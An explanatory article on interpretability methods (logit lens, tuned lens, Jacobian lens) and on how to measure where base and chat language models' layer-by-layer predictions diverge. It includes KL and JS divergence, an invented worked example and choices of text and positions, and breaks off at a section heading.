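# Comparing base and chat models layer by layer with the logit lens

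## How a prediction is read from a middle layer

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers usually make one in two stages, and many release the result of each. The first stage produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text from a very large collection. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a chat model, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Both models run text through the same sequence of layers, and anyone who has downloaded them can record the numbers each layer outputs. So when the two models predict different next words, it makes sense to ask at which layer the difference appears.

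People can't interpret the recorded numbers directly, so they need a decoder. The simplest is the logit lens, which takes the step the model uses to turn its last layer into a prediction and applies it to an earlier layer.

### One running vector

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because the logit lens was first used on it. Its largest version has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it represents each input token as a vector of 1,600 numbers. Each token's first vector comes from a lookup table called the embedding matrix.

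Each layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. Its MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + attention update + MLP update

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, and h_0 is the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It does no processing itself, but is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added, and all communication between layers goes through it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, writes the sum out in full. Because the vector is a sum,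 whatever one layer adds stays in it unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

After the last layer, number L, three operations produce the prediction. A normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the result and gives each token a score, its logit. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In symbols:

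p_L = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

The model predicts the next token at every position at once. Each position has its own column of residual stream vectors, one for each layer, and the model uses the last vector at position i to predict the token at position i+1.

### The logit lens

The logit lens is the same formula with an earlier layer in it:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens amounts to ignoring the updates made after layer l. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so the last vector equals the vector at layer l, h_l, plus all the later updates. The model's true output is softmax(W_U norm(h_l + later updates)), and the logit lens sets the later updates to zero. People often describe the result as what the model would predict if it stopped at layer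 l, which is fair as long as one remembers that the model never stops there and that nobody trained layer l to produce an output.

Some papers omit the normalization from the formula to simplify the notation, but it matters in practice. Doubling the length of a vector doubles its logits, which makes the softmax distribution more peaked. Without normalization, a difference in vector length between two layers could therefore look like a difference in confidence.

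Every layer's vector has 1,600 numbers, so the unembedding matrix W_U can convert any of them into 50,257 probabilities, just as it would convert a vector of random noise. Whether a middle layer's probabilities make sense is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could easily have been no. The blog post that introduced the method, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), gives the example of a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. The model's output would be identical, but its middle layers would decode to nonsense, because W_U is fitted to the directions used in the last layer.

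Nostalgebraist offers two reasons why a trained model would keep all its layers in roughly the same coordinates, with the vector moving steadily towards the output. First, a layer computes x + f(x), which preserves the existing directions by default, so there is no pressure to switch to new ones. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it fits some models better than others. The plain logit lens works poorly on several later model families, and the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens try to fix this by first translating each layer's vector into the final layer's coordinates.

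The lens's output before the first layer should depend on the model. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the decoded embedding is close to the input token. In a model that learns the two matrices separately, the unembedding may not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues argue that the product of the two matrices tends to represent which tokens commonly follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

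### What the lens showed in GPT-2

For the main demonstration, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the most probable token at every second layer, for twenty consecutive positions. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave wrong tokens of the right kind (for example, the right part of speech), and then better candidates, which the remaining layers reordered and sharpened. Not every position went through all of these phases.

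After "GPT-3, an", the middle layers favoured words like "enormous" and "massive". After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top continuation was first "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and in later layers the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" and finally a comma, though the abstract has "billion". As this last case shows, the lens tracks the approach to the model's own output, whether or not that output is right.

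The top token is only part of a layer's prediction, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank each layer gave to the token the model finally predicted. That token usually ranked near the top by the middle of the network.

But some tokens reached the top of the ranking only in late layers. In one test, the text explained that people saying "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, and a second sentence then repeated the same phrase up to the point where "plasma" should come again. GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the lens showed it far down the ranking until the last few layers, even though it could be copied from the first sentence. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025), a single-author preprint, shows the opposite case in a GPT-2 with far fewer layers. In a sentence about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton,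 "in" after "figure" and "of" after "field" ranked first from an early layer onward, while their probabilities kept rising.

These are single examples from small, old models, but they show that the depth at which a prediction forms varies from token to token within one model. This matters when comparing two models, because an average over all tokens mixes easy function words with rare copied nouns. Nostalgebraist was also careful about the word "lens", and expected the vectors to hold other information that token probabilities would not reveal.

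### Base model, chat model, chat template

Post-training adjusts the base model's weights so that it produces the replies its developers want. Developers commonly start by training it on example conversations, then reward replies that people or automated graders prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The resulting model still continues a sequence of tokens.

A chat template arranges a list of messages into one string of tokens, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and who is speaking. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly released models, describes two chat models made from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One encloses each user message between a pair of instruction markers. The other, Zephyr-7B, puts a marker with the speaker's role before each message. According to Hugging Face, either model would do much worse with the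 wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

A chat model learns the chat template during post-training, but a base model has not been trained to use it. This complicates the comparison, because input that suits one model is unfamiliar to the other.

In other respects the pair is about as comparable as two neural networks can be. The base and chat models have the same number of layers and vectors of the same length. More importantly, the chat model's layer 20 started out as the base model's layer 20, weight for weight, and post-training moved it from there. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, a single-author preprint, uses six released pairs of this kind: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. (The figure before the B is the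 number of weights in billions.)

The shared starting point matters more for comparing the models' vectors than for comparing their decoded predictions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes, since rotating it along with every matrix that touches it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Two separately trained models could therefore hold the same information in unrelated directions, and subtracting one model's vector from the other's would be uninformative. A chat model inherits its axes from the base model, so the difference between their vectors may be meaningful. Comparing decoded predictions doesn't require shared axes, because each model's own unembedding converts its vectors into probabilities over tokens. Where the models share a vocabulary, those probabilities refer to the same tokens.

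### Measuring how far apart two predictions are

A comparison then comes down to pairs of probability distributions, and it needs a number for how different they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For distributions P and Q over the vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over every token x. In words: for each token, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under P than under Q, and average these values, weighting each token by its probability under P. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

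KL is not symmetric. If a middle layer splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the final layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(layer‖final) is 0.51 nats and KL(final‖layer) is 0.37 nats. A reported value therefore means little unless the reader knows which distribution came first. Nostalgebraist plotted KL(final‖layer), whereas Zhou uses KL(layer‖final). KL also has no upper limit. It grows very large when the second distribution gives almost no probability to a token that the first favours, and some values in nostalgebraist's plots far exceeded 30 nats.

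The size of the jump between the input and the first layer depends on the reference point. Those plots measured KL divergence from the output and showed an enormous jump followed by smooth progress, so nostalgebraist mistakenly concluded that GPT-2 discards its input at once. Two commenters objected that KL does not measure distance along a path, and suggested measuring from the input instead. When the same activations were measured that way, the jump was still there but far smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000. The first "plasma" in the plasma text kept its rank especially well, which may be how GPT-2 could copy it later.

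The Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS, avoids the problem of direction. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q), and takes the mean:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

JS divergence is the same whichever order P and Q are in, and it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. For the two-token example it is 0.10. It suits comparisons where neither distribution is the natural reference, such as two neighbouring layers of one model, or the base and chat models at the same layer.

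With the lens and these two measures, we can make the opening question more specific by asking at what depth the base and chat models' predictions diverge, and for which tokens. To answer it, we give both models the same text and decode every layer. At the start of a reply to a dangerous request, the chat model's final layer may predict an apology while the base model's predicts an ordinary continuation. That difference might already be visible a third of the way through the layers, or it might appear only in the last few. Elsewhere, the models may predict the same token but reach it at different depths, which comparing their outputs would not reveal. Zhou is concerned mainly with this second case.

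## Which distances, texts and positions to compare

Researchers use "the layer where the base and chat models diverge" for at least four different measurements. They can compare the two models with each other at a given layer, compare each model's prediction at a layer with its own final output, follow one chosen token through the layers, or compare the vectors directly, without decoding them. These measurements can give different layers for the same sentence. The result also depends on what text the models read and which positions in it the researcher counts.

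### Four quantities

The most literal option is same-layer distance. Give both models the same text, decode layer l of each, and measure how far apart the two distributions are:

same-layer distance = JS(base at layer l, chat at layer l)

The distance between the two models' logit-lens distributions at layer l shows whether they would predict the same next token if stopped there. At the last layer, it is the difference between their outputs, and many studies measure only that. For example, *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares a base model with versions trained further on maths with reinforcement learning. The team chose JS over KL partly because JS stays defined when one distribution gives a token zero probability, which happens when researchers save memory by keeping only the most probable tokens.

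*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte of text between the outputs of a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, across 66 such pairs. The median was 0.95 for randomly paired models of the same type and 2.2 for models of different types. The same study decoded the layers of 50 models with the logit lens and found a median KL of 3.0 between neighbouring layers, with a very wide spread. Going up one layer inside a model therefore typically changes the decoded prediction more than fine-tuning changes the final one, so comparing layer 20 of one model with layer 21 of the other would mostly measure the difference in depth.

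Distance to own final prediction never compares the two models directly. For each model separately, it is

KL(layer l ‖ final layer)

and it falls to zero at the last layer. It tells us how much the layers after l still change the prediction. Zhou computes one curve for the base model and one for the chat model, and the amount by which the chat curve lies above the base curve in late layers is the convergence gap. (Zhou's paper also uses that name for the distance itself, which can confuse a reader who compares numbers.) Belrose and colleagues had plotted the same kind of curve in 2023 for a chat model, Vicuna 13B, but to compare lenses. They didn't plot its base model beside it.

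A token trajectory is the probability or rank of one chosen token at each layer. If two trajectories in the same model cross, one token overtakes the other at that layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives simple examples from a 12-layer model. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" is the top-ranked token from the first layer onward. In another sentence, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the second-to-last layer.

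*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses trajectories to study why models sometimes use a word they were told to avoid. It traces the word's probability through all 28 layers of a model, with and without the instruction, on prompts where the word is otherwise almost certain. Without the instruction, the word's final probability was 0.94 on the prompts where the model later failed and 0.93 on those where it later succeeded. With the instruction, it was 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes. In the successes, the probability climbed until about layer 25 and then fell, so the curves separated only in the last few layers. The same method works for comparing a base and a chat model, with the two models in place of the two prompts.

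A trajectory follows only the token the researcher picks, so tracing "sorry" will miss a refusal that starts with "I can't". *Darkness Visible* traces the correct token, but 53% of the tokens in its test never ranked first at any layer, so they have no winning layer to report.

The last quantity is the similarity of the raw activations. The usual measure for a pair of vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

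cos(b, c) = (b · c) / (|b| |c|)

Here b and c are the base and chat models' residual stream vectors at the same layer and position. A value of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Cosine similarity shows whether post-training has changed what the layer passes on, including changes that don't show up in the token probabilities. But two nearly parallel vectors can still decode to different top tokens if the small difference between them lies in a direction that the unembedding weights heavily. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare how the two models arrange a whole set of inputs.

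### An invented example

Suppose both models have been given a question about the capital of France and are about to produce the first token of the reply. Each model has 32 layers, and to keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "The" and "Sure". All the numbers are made up, and distances are in nats.

| Layer | Base: Paris, The, Sure | Chat: Paris, The, Sure | Same-layer JS | Base to own final (KL) | Chat to own final (KL) |
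|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| 26 | 0.16, 0.79, 0.05 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 28 | 0.12, 0.83, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.38, 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.08, 0.87, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.23, 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

At layer 24 the two models' predictions are very similar. Both favour "The", and the same-layer distance is 0.03 out of a maximum of 0.69. But the chat model's distance to its own final prediction is 1.05, against 0.14 for the base model. Someone who saw only the last two columns might conclude that post-training had already changed the model a lot by layer 24.

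Most of the 1.05 comes from "The". The chat model gives it a probability of 0.55 at layer 24 and 0.10 at the end, which contributes 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.10), or 0.94. "Paris" adds 0.40 and "Sure" subtracts 0.29. So the distance is large because the chat model's prediction at layer 24 is much like the base model's, and later layers replace it.

If the chat model's layer 24 were exactly the same as the base model's, the same-layer distance would be zero, and the chat model's distance to its own final prediction would rise to 1.65. A change in the final prediction can therefore produce a large distance to it even when the middle layers are unchanged. If the chat model had instead already reached its final distribution by layer 24, its distance to its own final prediction would be zero, and the same-layer distance would be 0.38.

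I think this makes each quantity hard to interpret without the other. A large convergence gap is consistent with a chat model whose predictions stay close to the base model's until the late layers and then change. It is also consistent with one whose middle-layer predictions already differ from the base model's and are still far from its own final prediction. The same-layer distance distinguishes these cases.

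Controlling for confidence doesn't settle the question, because the two models can be similarly confident in different tokens. One of Zhou's controls matches positions where the models end with similar confidence, similar entropy (how spread out the distribution is) and a similar lead for the top token. In the example, the base model ends with 0.90 on "The" and the chat model with 0.85 on "Sure". A matching procedure could well treat these as comparable, and the gap would remain. Zhou also reports checks that leave out the final distribution.

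### Where a threshold puts the layer

To pick a single "divergence layer" from a curve, a researcher has to choose how much difference counts as divergence, and the result depends on that choice. In the table, a threshold of 0.05 on the same-layer distance puts the divergence at layer 26, 0.10 at layer 28, 0.20 at layer 30, and 0.30 at layer 32. If the criterion is instead that the two models' top tokens differ, the divergence is at layer 28, where "Sure" overtakes "The" in the chat model.

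Published definitions of when a single model settles on a prediction differ in the same way. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, define a token's settling depth as the first layer where the JS divergence from the final distribution falls to a threshold of 0.5. They count a token as "deep-thinking" if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, looks for the layer from which the top choice stays the same as the final one.

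These rules give different results for the invented chat model. At layer 24, its JS divergence from its own final distribution is 0.23, well below the 0.5 threshold. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the prediction has settled by then, and the token isn't a deep-thinking one. But the top token at that layer is still "The", and under Hu's rule the prediction settles at layer 28. Chen and colleagues also use the first layer where the distance reaches the threshold, even if it rises again afterwards, whereas Hu's rule requires the top token to stay the same.

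*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each architecture. This is reasonable if the shapes of decoded curves differ between model families, but a difference in settling layer between two families could then come partly from the thresholds.

The layer at which the distance crosses a threshold also depends on whether the researcher averages over tokens before or after finding it. Suppose that the same-layer distance jumps from 0 to 0.4 at layer 10 for half of the tokens and at layer 30 for the other half. The average curve is at 0.2 between those layers, so a threshold of 0.1 gives layer 10 and a threshold of 0.3 gives layer 30. Finding the layer for each token first and then averaging gives layer 20, where the distance doesn't jump for any token. Showing the whole curve avoids most of this problem. Zhou reports thresholds only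 as summaries of the curves and doesn't base the argument on any one threshold.

### Who wrote the text

If each model generates its own reply, one may begin with "The" and the other with "Sure", and some of the difference in their later predictions then comes from the different preceding text. Feeding both models identical token IDs avoids this. Each model's next-token prediction can then be recorded at every position, whatever token actually comes next. This requires a shared tokenizer, which base and chat pairs usually have.

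The chat model usually writes the text used for the comparison. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave questions to a chat model and had it answer greedily, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they fed the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. Over 1,000 examples with the 7B Llama 2 pair, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

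The disagreement shrank as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked better than fifth on average among the base model's predictions, and near the end the base model's probability for it could approach 1. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) replayed answers in a similar way and found that the disagreement between a base and an instruction-tuned model falls and then stays low.

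Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training is "superficial" and mostly teaches style. But part of the high agreement comes from the fixed history. The first 99 tokens of a helpful answer are strong evidence of what sort of document the base model is continuing. Lin and colleagues note that even the words "Thank you for asking! The" can be enough to get a fluent answer from the base model. Agreement at token 100 therefore shows that the base model can continue the chat model's answer, but it might not have written the first 99 tokens itself.

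In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team treats the tuned model's text as a reference path and asks how the base model would have to change to follow it. For Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths problems, the JS divergence between the base and tuned models was near zero at more than 83% of positions under one reinforcement learning method, and at more than 98% under a more restrictive one. The differences were largest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, produced larger differences throughout. The team acknowledges that the base model may look uncertain partly because the fine-tuned model's text is unfamiliar to it.

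Base-written text reverses the problem, since the chat model has to continue something it would not have written. The text is also often poor. According to Lin and colleagues, base models may respond to a question by repeating it or making up more questions. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) notes that base models don't produce an end-of-turn token, so they keep writing until they reach the length limit. A base-written "answer" may therefore contain a long stretch with no counterpart in a chat reply. When Zhou replayed both kinds of text, the convergence gap kept its sign on base-written text but was smaller and less certain.

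The main advantage of human-written text is that it favours neither model's choices. But ordinary web pages resemble both models' pretraining data and may contain few places where a chat model would behave differently. Human answers to user questions are more relevant to the comparison, but their style differs from both models'. I don't think there is a neutral source. Running both chat-written and base-written text through the two models and reporting both sets of results at least shows how much the choice of text matters.

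### Whether the base model sees the chat template

The tokens before the reply also need to match, but the base and chat models may come with different chat templates, and some base models have none. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* compared three pairs of models. Qwen3-8B-Base comes with the same template as its chat model. The two Qwen3-1.7B models come with different templates, so the study applied the chat model's to both. Seed-OSS-36B-Base has no template, so the study used one from another model.

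Using the chat template for both models, or for neither, keeps the token IDs identical, but either way one model may get unfamiliar input. Giving the base model plain text and the chat model templated text is closest to how people use them, but the two models then have different tokens before the reply, even if the reply is the same. Any difference between the models' results then combines the effects of the new weights and the new prompt.

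Three runs on the same reply can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the chat template. The first run uses the base model on plain text, the second uses the chat model on plain text, and the third uses the chat model with its template. The first two runs differ only in the weights, and the last two differ only in the template. Zhou does this for four model families, and the convergence gap shrinks without the template but doesn't disappear.

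### Which positions to count

The simplest policy is to use every position. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned logits at all positions in a dataset to identify what a model learned in fine-tuning. One of its methods ranks tokens by how often their logit changes are among the largest. With enough text, this can reveal a pattern that is weak at any single position.

An average over all positions is less informative for a question about depth, because the models hardly differ at most positions and the average gives very little weight to the exceptions, which can matter a great deal. In one experiment in *Sparse but Critical*, the base model wrote the answers, but the tuned model supplied the token wherever their distributions were far apart. Replacing about 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from about 8% to over 25%,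 the tuned model's level.

The mix of tokens also affects the average, as the GPT-2 examples suggested. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that rare tokens converge at later layers than common ones in all five Pythia models it tests, under both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Predictions will therefore tend to settle later on text with more rare words, even in the same model. A fixed history controls for this when both models read the same text, but not when a researcher compares, say, refusals with recipes, since these contain different words.

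Another option is to compare the models only where they predict the first token of the response, as *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) does for fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B. At that point the models have read only the prompt, so there is no need to choose whose response to give them, and each prompt counts once regardless of how long its answer would be.

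But the first token of a chat reply is unusual. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that, on average, Gemma4-31B-it put 99.5% of its probability on its top opening token, and Qwen3.6-27B put 97.4%. Yet forcing the models to start with one of the other top 20 tokens hardly changed the share of correct answers. A first-token comparison may therefore find a huge difference that reflects only a habit of opening replies in a certain way. The template also matters most here, because the reply has no earlier words to give the base model context about what kind of text is coming.

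The first-token comparison of LLaMA-3-8B can also miss changes it should detect. To keep irrelevant tokens from distorting the result, the study uses only the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens and rescales the probabilities over those ten. If the base model favoured a token that the fine-tuned model ranks eleventh, the calculation leaves that token out.

The third option is to compare the models at their first disagreement. Both start from the same prompt and choose tokens greedily, continuing as long as they pick the same token and stopping where their top choices differ. Both models would have written all the generated text up to that point, so it favours neither. The position also supplies one token from each model, which is convenient for token trajectories. In the invented example, these would be "The" and "Sure".

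*Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) introduced a measure like this to check how far a compressed model departs from the original. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) applies the idea to base models and their descendants, starting from a prompt without the chat template. Zhou warns against treating the first disagreement as an average token, and several reasons support this warning.

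Base and chat models tend to disagree where the base model's top token has a low probability. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared Llama 2 70B with its chat version on school maths problems. Where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the two models disagreed more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of positions had a top probability below 0.5, but these included over 80% of the positions where the chat model's choice fell outside the base model's top three. At such positions several tokens have similar probabilities, so a small change is enough to alter which one ranks first. The strength of this tendency may depend on the training. In *Sparse but Critical*, the less restrictive training method also changed many predictions that had a high probability under the base model.

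Selecting only positions where the models disagree also guarantees that the endpoint has moved, which, as we saw above, can by itself produce a large distance to own final prediction. A study that measures this distance only at disagreements should therefore expect larger values than one that samples positions at random, and it can't use those values to estimate how differently the models process ordinary text. The first disagreement also differs from later ones. When Zhou exchanged late layers between models, randomly chosen later disagreements showed only 56% of the effect seen at the first.

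Finally, some disagreements come only from rounding. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared a model's greedy output with its output when it checked four proposed tokens at a time, a common way to speed up generation. The outputs would be identical in exact arithmetic, but 32% of 150 prompts had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. If a base and chat model first disagree at token 100, the top candidate tokens may therefore have been nearly tied there, and batching the same calculation differently could have moved the disagreement elsewhere. Comparing a model with itself in this way gives a noise floor. Requiring a clear lead for each model's top token would remove many of the accidental disagreements, but also some real ones, because the base model is often unsure where the two disagree.

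## Choosing a decoder for two models

Every quantity in the last section except the similarity of raw activations can change with the choice of decoder. The logit lens gives wrong probabilities when a middle layer doesn't use the last layer's coordinates, and in a comparison of two models this error can make layers look more or less similar than they are. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens reduce the error, but a researcher comparing two models then has to decide whether to translate each model's activations separately or use one translation for both.

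### Where the plain lens fails

The logit lens can give the wrong answer at a layer even when later layers can use what that layer stored. For example, a model's residual stream might have only two numbers, with (0, 1) as the unembedding's row for "Paris" and (1, 0) as its row for "London". At layer 10 the model stores the answer "Paris" as (1, 0), and a later layer subtracts that vector and adds (0, 1), so the final output is correct. But the logit lens multiplies the layer-10 vector by the two rows, which gives "London" a logit of 1 and "Paris" a logit of 0.

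*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that training allows each layer to store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

Belrose and colleagues collected the main evidence in 2023. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, even an extended logit lens, which also ran the vector through the model's last layer, gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token. This kind of failure would hide differences between a base model and its chat version. Both models read the same text, so both readouts would repeat the same input token, and the same-layer distance would be close to zero whatever else the vectors contained.

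"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also measures bias, meaning how far the lens's average prediction over a large body of text departs from the model's own average prediction. An unbiased lens can be wrong at any one position, but over the whole text it gives each word as much probability as the model does. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. Bias can distort token trajectories, because a word that the lens gives too little probability in the middle layers will appear to become more likely towards the end even if the later layers add no information about the text.

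The likely cause is that the vectors' statistics change with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the vectors (which numbers vary most across tokens and which vary together) at different layers of Pythia 12B. Two unusually large dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. After removing them, they found that the covariances became gradually less similar as the distance between layers grew, and that the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. The average vector also shifts. If the later layers tend to add roughly the same vector every time, the output step comes to depend on that vector, and the logit lens leaves it out.

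These models are now several years old, but later work suggests the same conclusion. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the logit lens's top tokens in early layers are mostly outside the thousand most common. So is most of the vocabulary, so random guessing would give roughly the same result. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, reports that what a unit adds in the middle of the network is unreadable through the raw unembedding, and that translating it first makes the content visible several layers earlier. That is a single-author preprint about an unusual architecture, so it is weak evidence about ordinary chat models.

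The logit lens remains useful near the end of the network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that it agrees closely with two more elaborate lenses over the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its failures are therefore less likely to affect claims about late layers, such as those about the convergence gap, than claims that two models diverge in the first third of the layers.

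### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a translation step before the final normalization and unembedding:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The vector b_l represents the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out. The square matrix A_l converts layer l's coordinates into those of the last layer. In the two-number example, an A_l that swaps the numbers would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens would output "Paris". Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, which Belrose and colleagues call the layer's translator.

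To fit the translators, they freeze the model, run it on text, and adjust A_l and b_l to make the following as small as possible on average:

KL(final layer ‖ tuned lens at layer l)

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, including its mistakes. If it were trained to predict the true next token, it might learn facts about language that the model hadn't inferred.

Fitting starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, which leaves the vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Fitting then runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Where possible, the text came from the model's pretraining validation set, with separate parts for fitting and evaluation. For a vector of 1,600 numbers, A_l has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding for GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 80 million. In tests, newly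 learned unembeddings needed more training and often predicted worse.

The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models tested. A translator fitted for one layer also worked on nearby layers with only a modest drop in performance. The drop was larger between layers whose covariances were less alike (covariance similarity and the size of the drop had a correlation of −0.78). This supports the idea that the translators correct for coordinates that drift from layer to layer.

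When comparing a base and a chat model, the tuned lens changes what a layer's distance to the model's own final prediction means. With the raw lens, a large distance can mean that later layers still have to change the prediction, or that the layer already contains the prediction in other coordinates. The tuned lens removes the second possibility as far as a matrix and an added vector can. But it is trained to minimize almost the same distance, with the two distributions in the opposite order from Zhou's. A small tuned-lens distance therefore means that the final prediction can be predicted from this layer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has already made that prediction there.

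### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic derive their translation from the model's later layers instead of training it to match the output. If we nudge one number in layer l's vector, we can record how every number in the final vector changes. Repeating this for each number in layer l's vector gives a square table called the Jacobian matrix. This matrix describes how the later layers transform small changes in each direction.

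A nudge at position t can also affect the final vectors at later positions, because attention carries information forward. And the effect of a nudge depends on the text. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general effect on what the model says with the particular use that the model makes of it in that prompt. So the Jacobian lens averages:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

The average runs over many prompts, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. The readout then has the familiar form:

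p_l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

This decoder is the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix. It averages over later positions, so it can rank a word highly because the model may say it several sentences later. Without the averaging, it would be closer to a next-token readout.

The default fit uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, far less text than the tuned lens needs, but it takes more computation. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, each prompt requires one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each number in the vector. Each backward pass gives one row of every layer's matrix. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 prompts, this means about four million backward passes, which can run in batches. After that, decoding a vector takes a single matrix multiplication. Fewer prompts may be enough. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens fitted on ten prompts recovered more of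 the concepts they were looking for than either of the other lenses.

Two Jacobian lenses may not be computed in exactly the same way. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the reference code sums over later positions, whereas the paper's formula averages over them, and the code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations are atypical. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measure the effect on the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. They report similar results across these choices, but the lenses for a base and chat pair should still be computed the same way.

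Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement, the J++-lens, is meant to reduce noise in the average. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines the eight with positive or negative weights. The weights are chosen so that the lens reveals intermediate steps in test questions, such as the heart when the question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A modified backward pass also keeps noise from compounding through the layers. The result is again one matrix per layer, but it depends on labelled questions as well as ordinary text.

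### How far the fitted lenses can be trusted on one model

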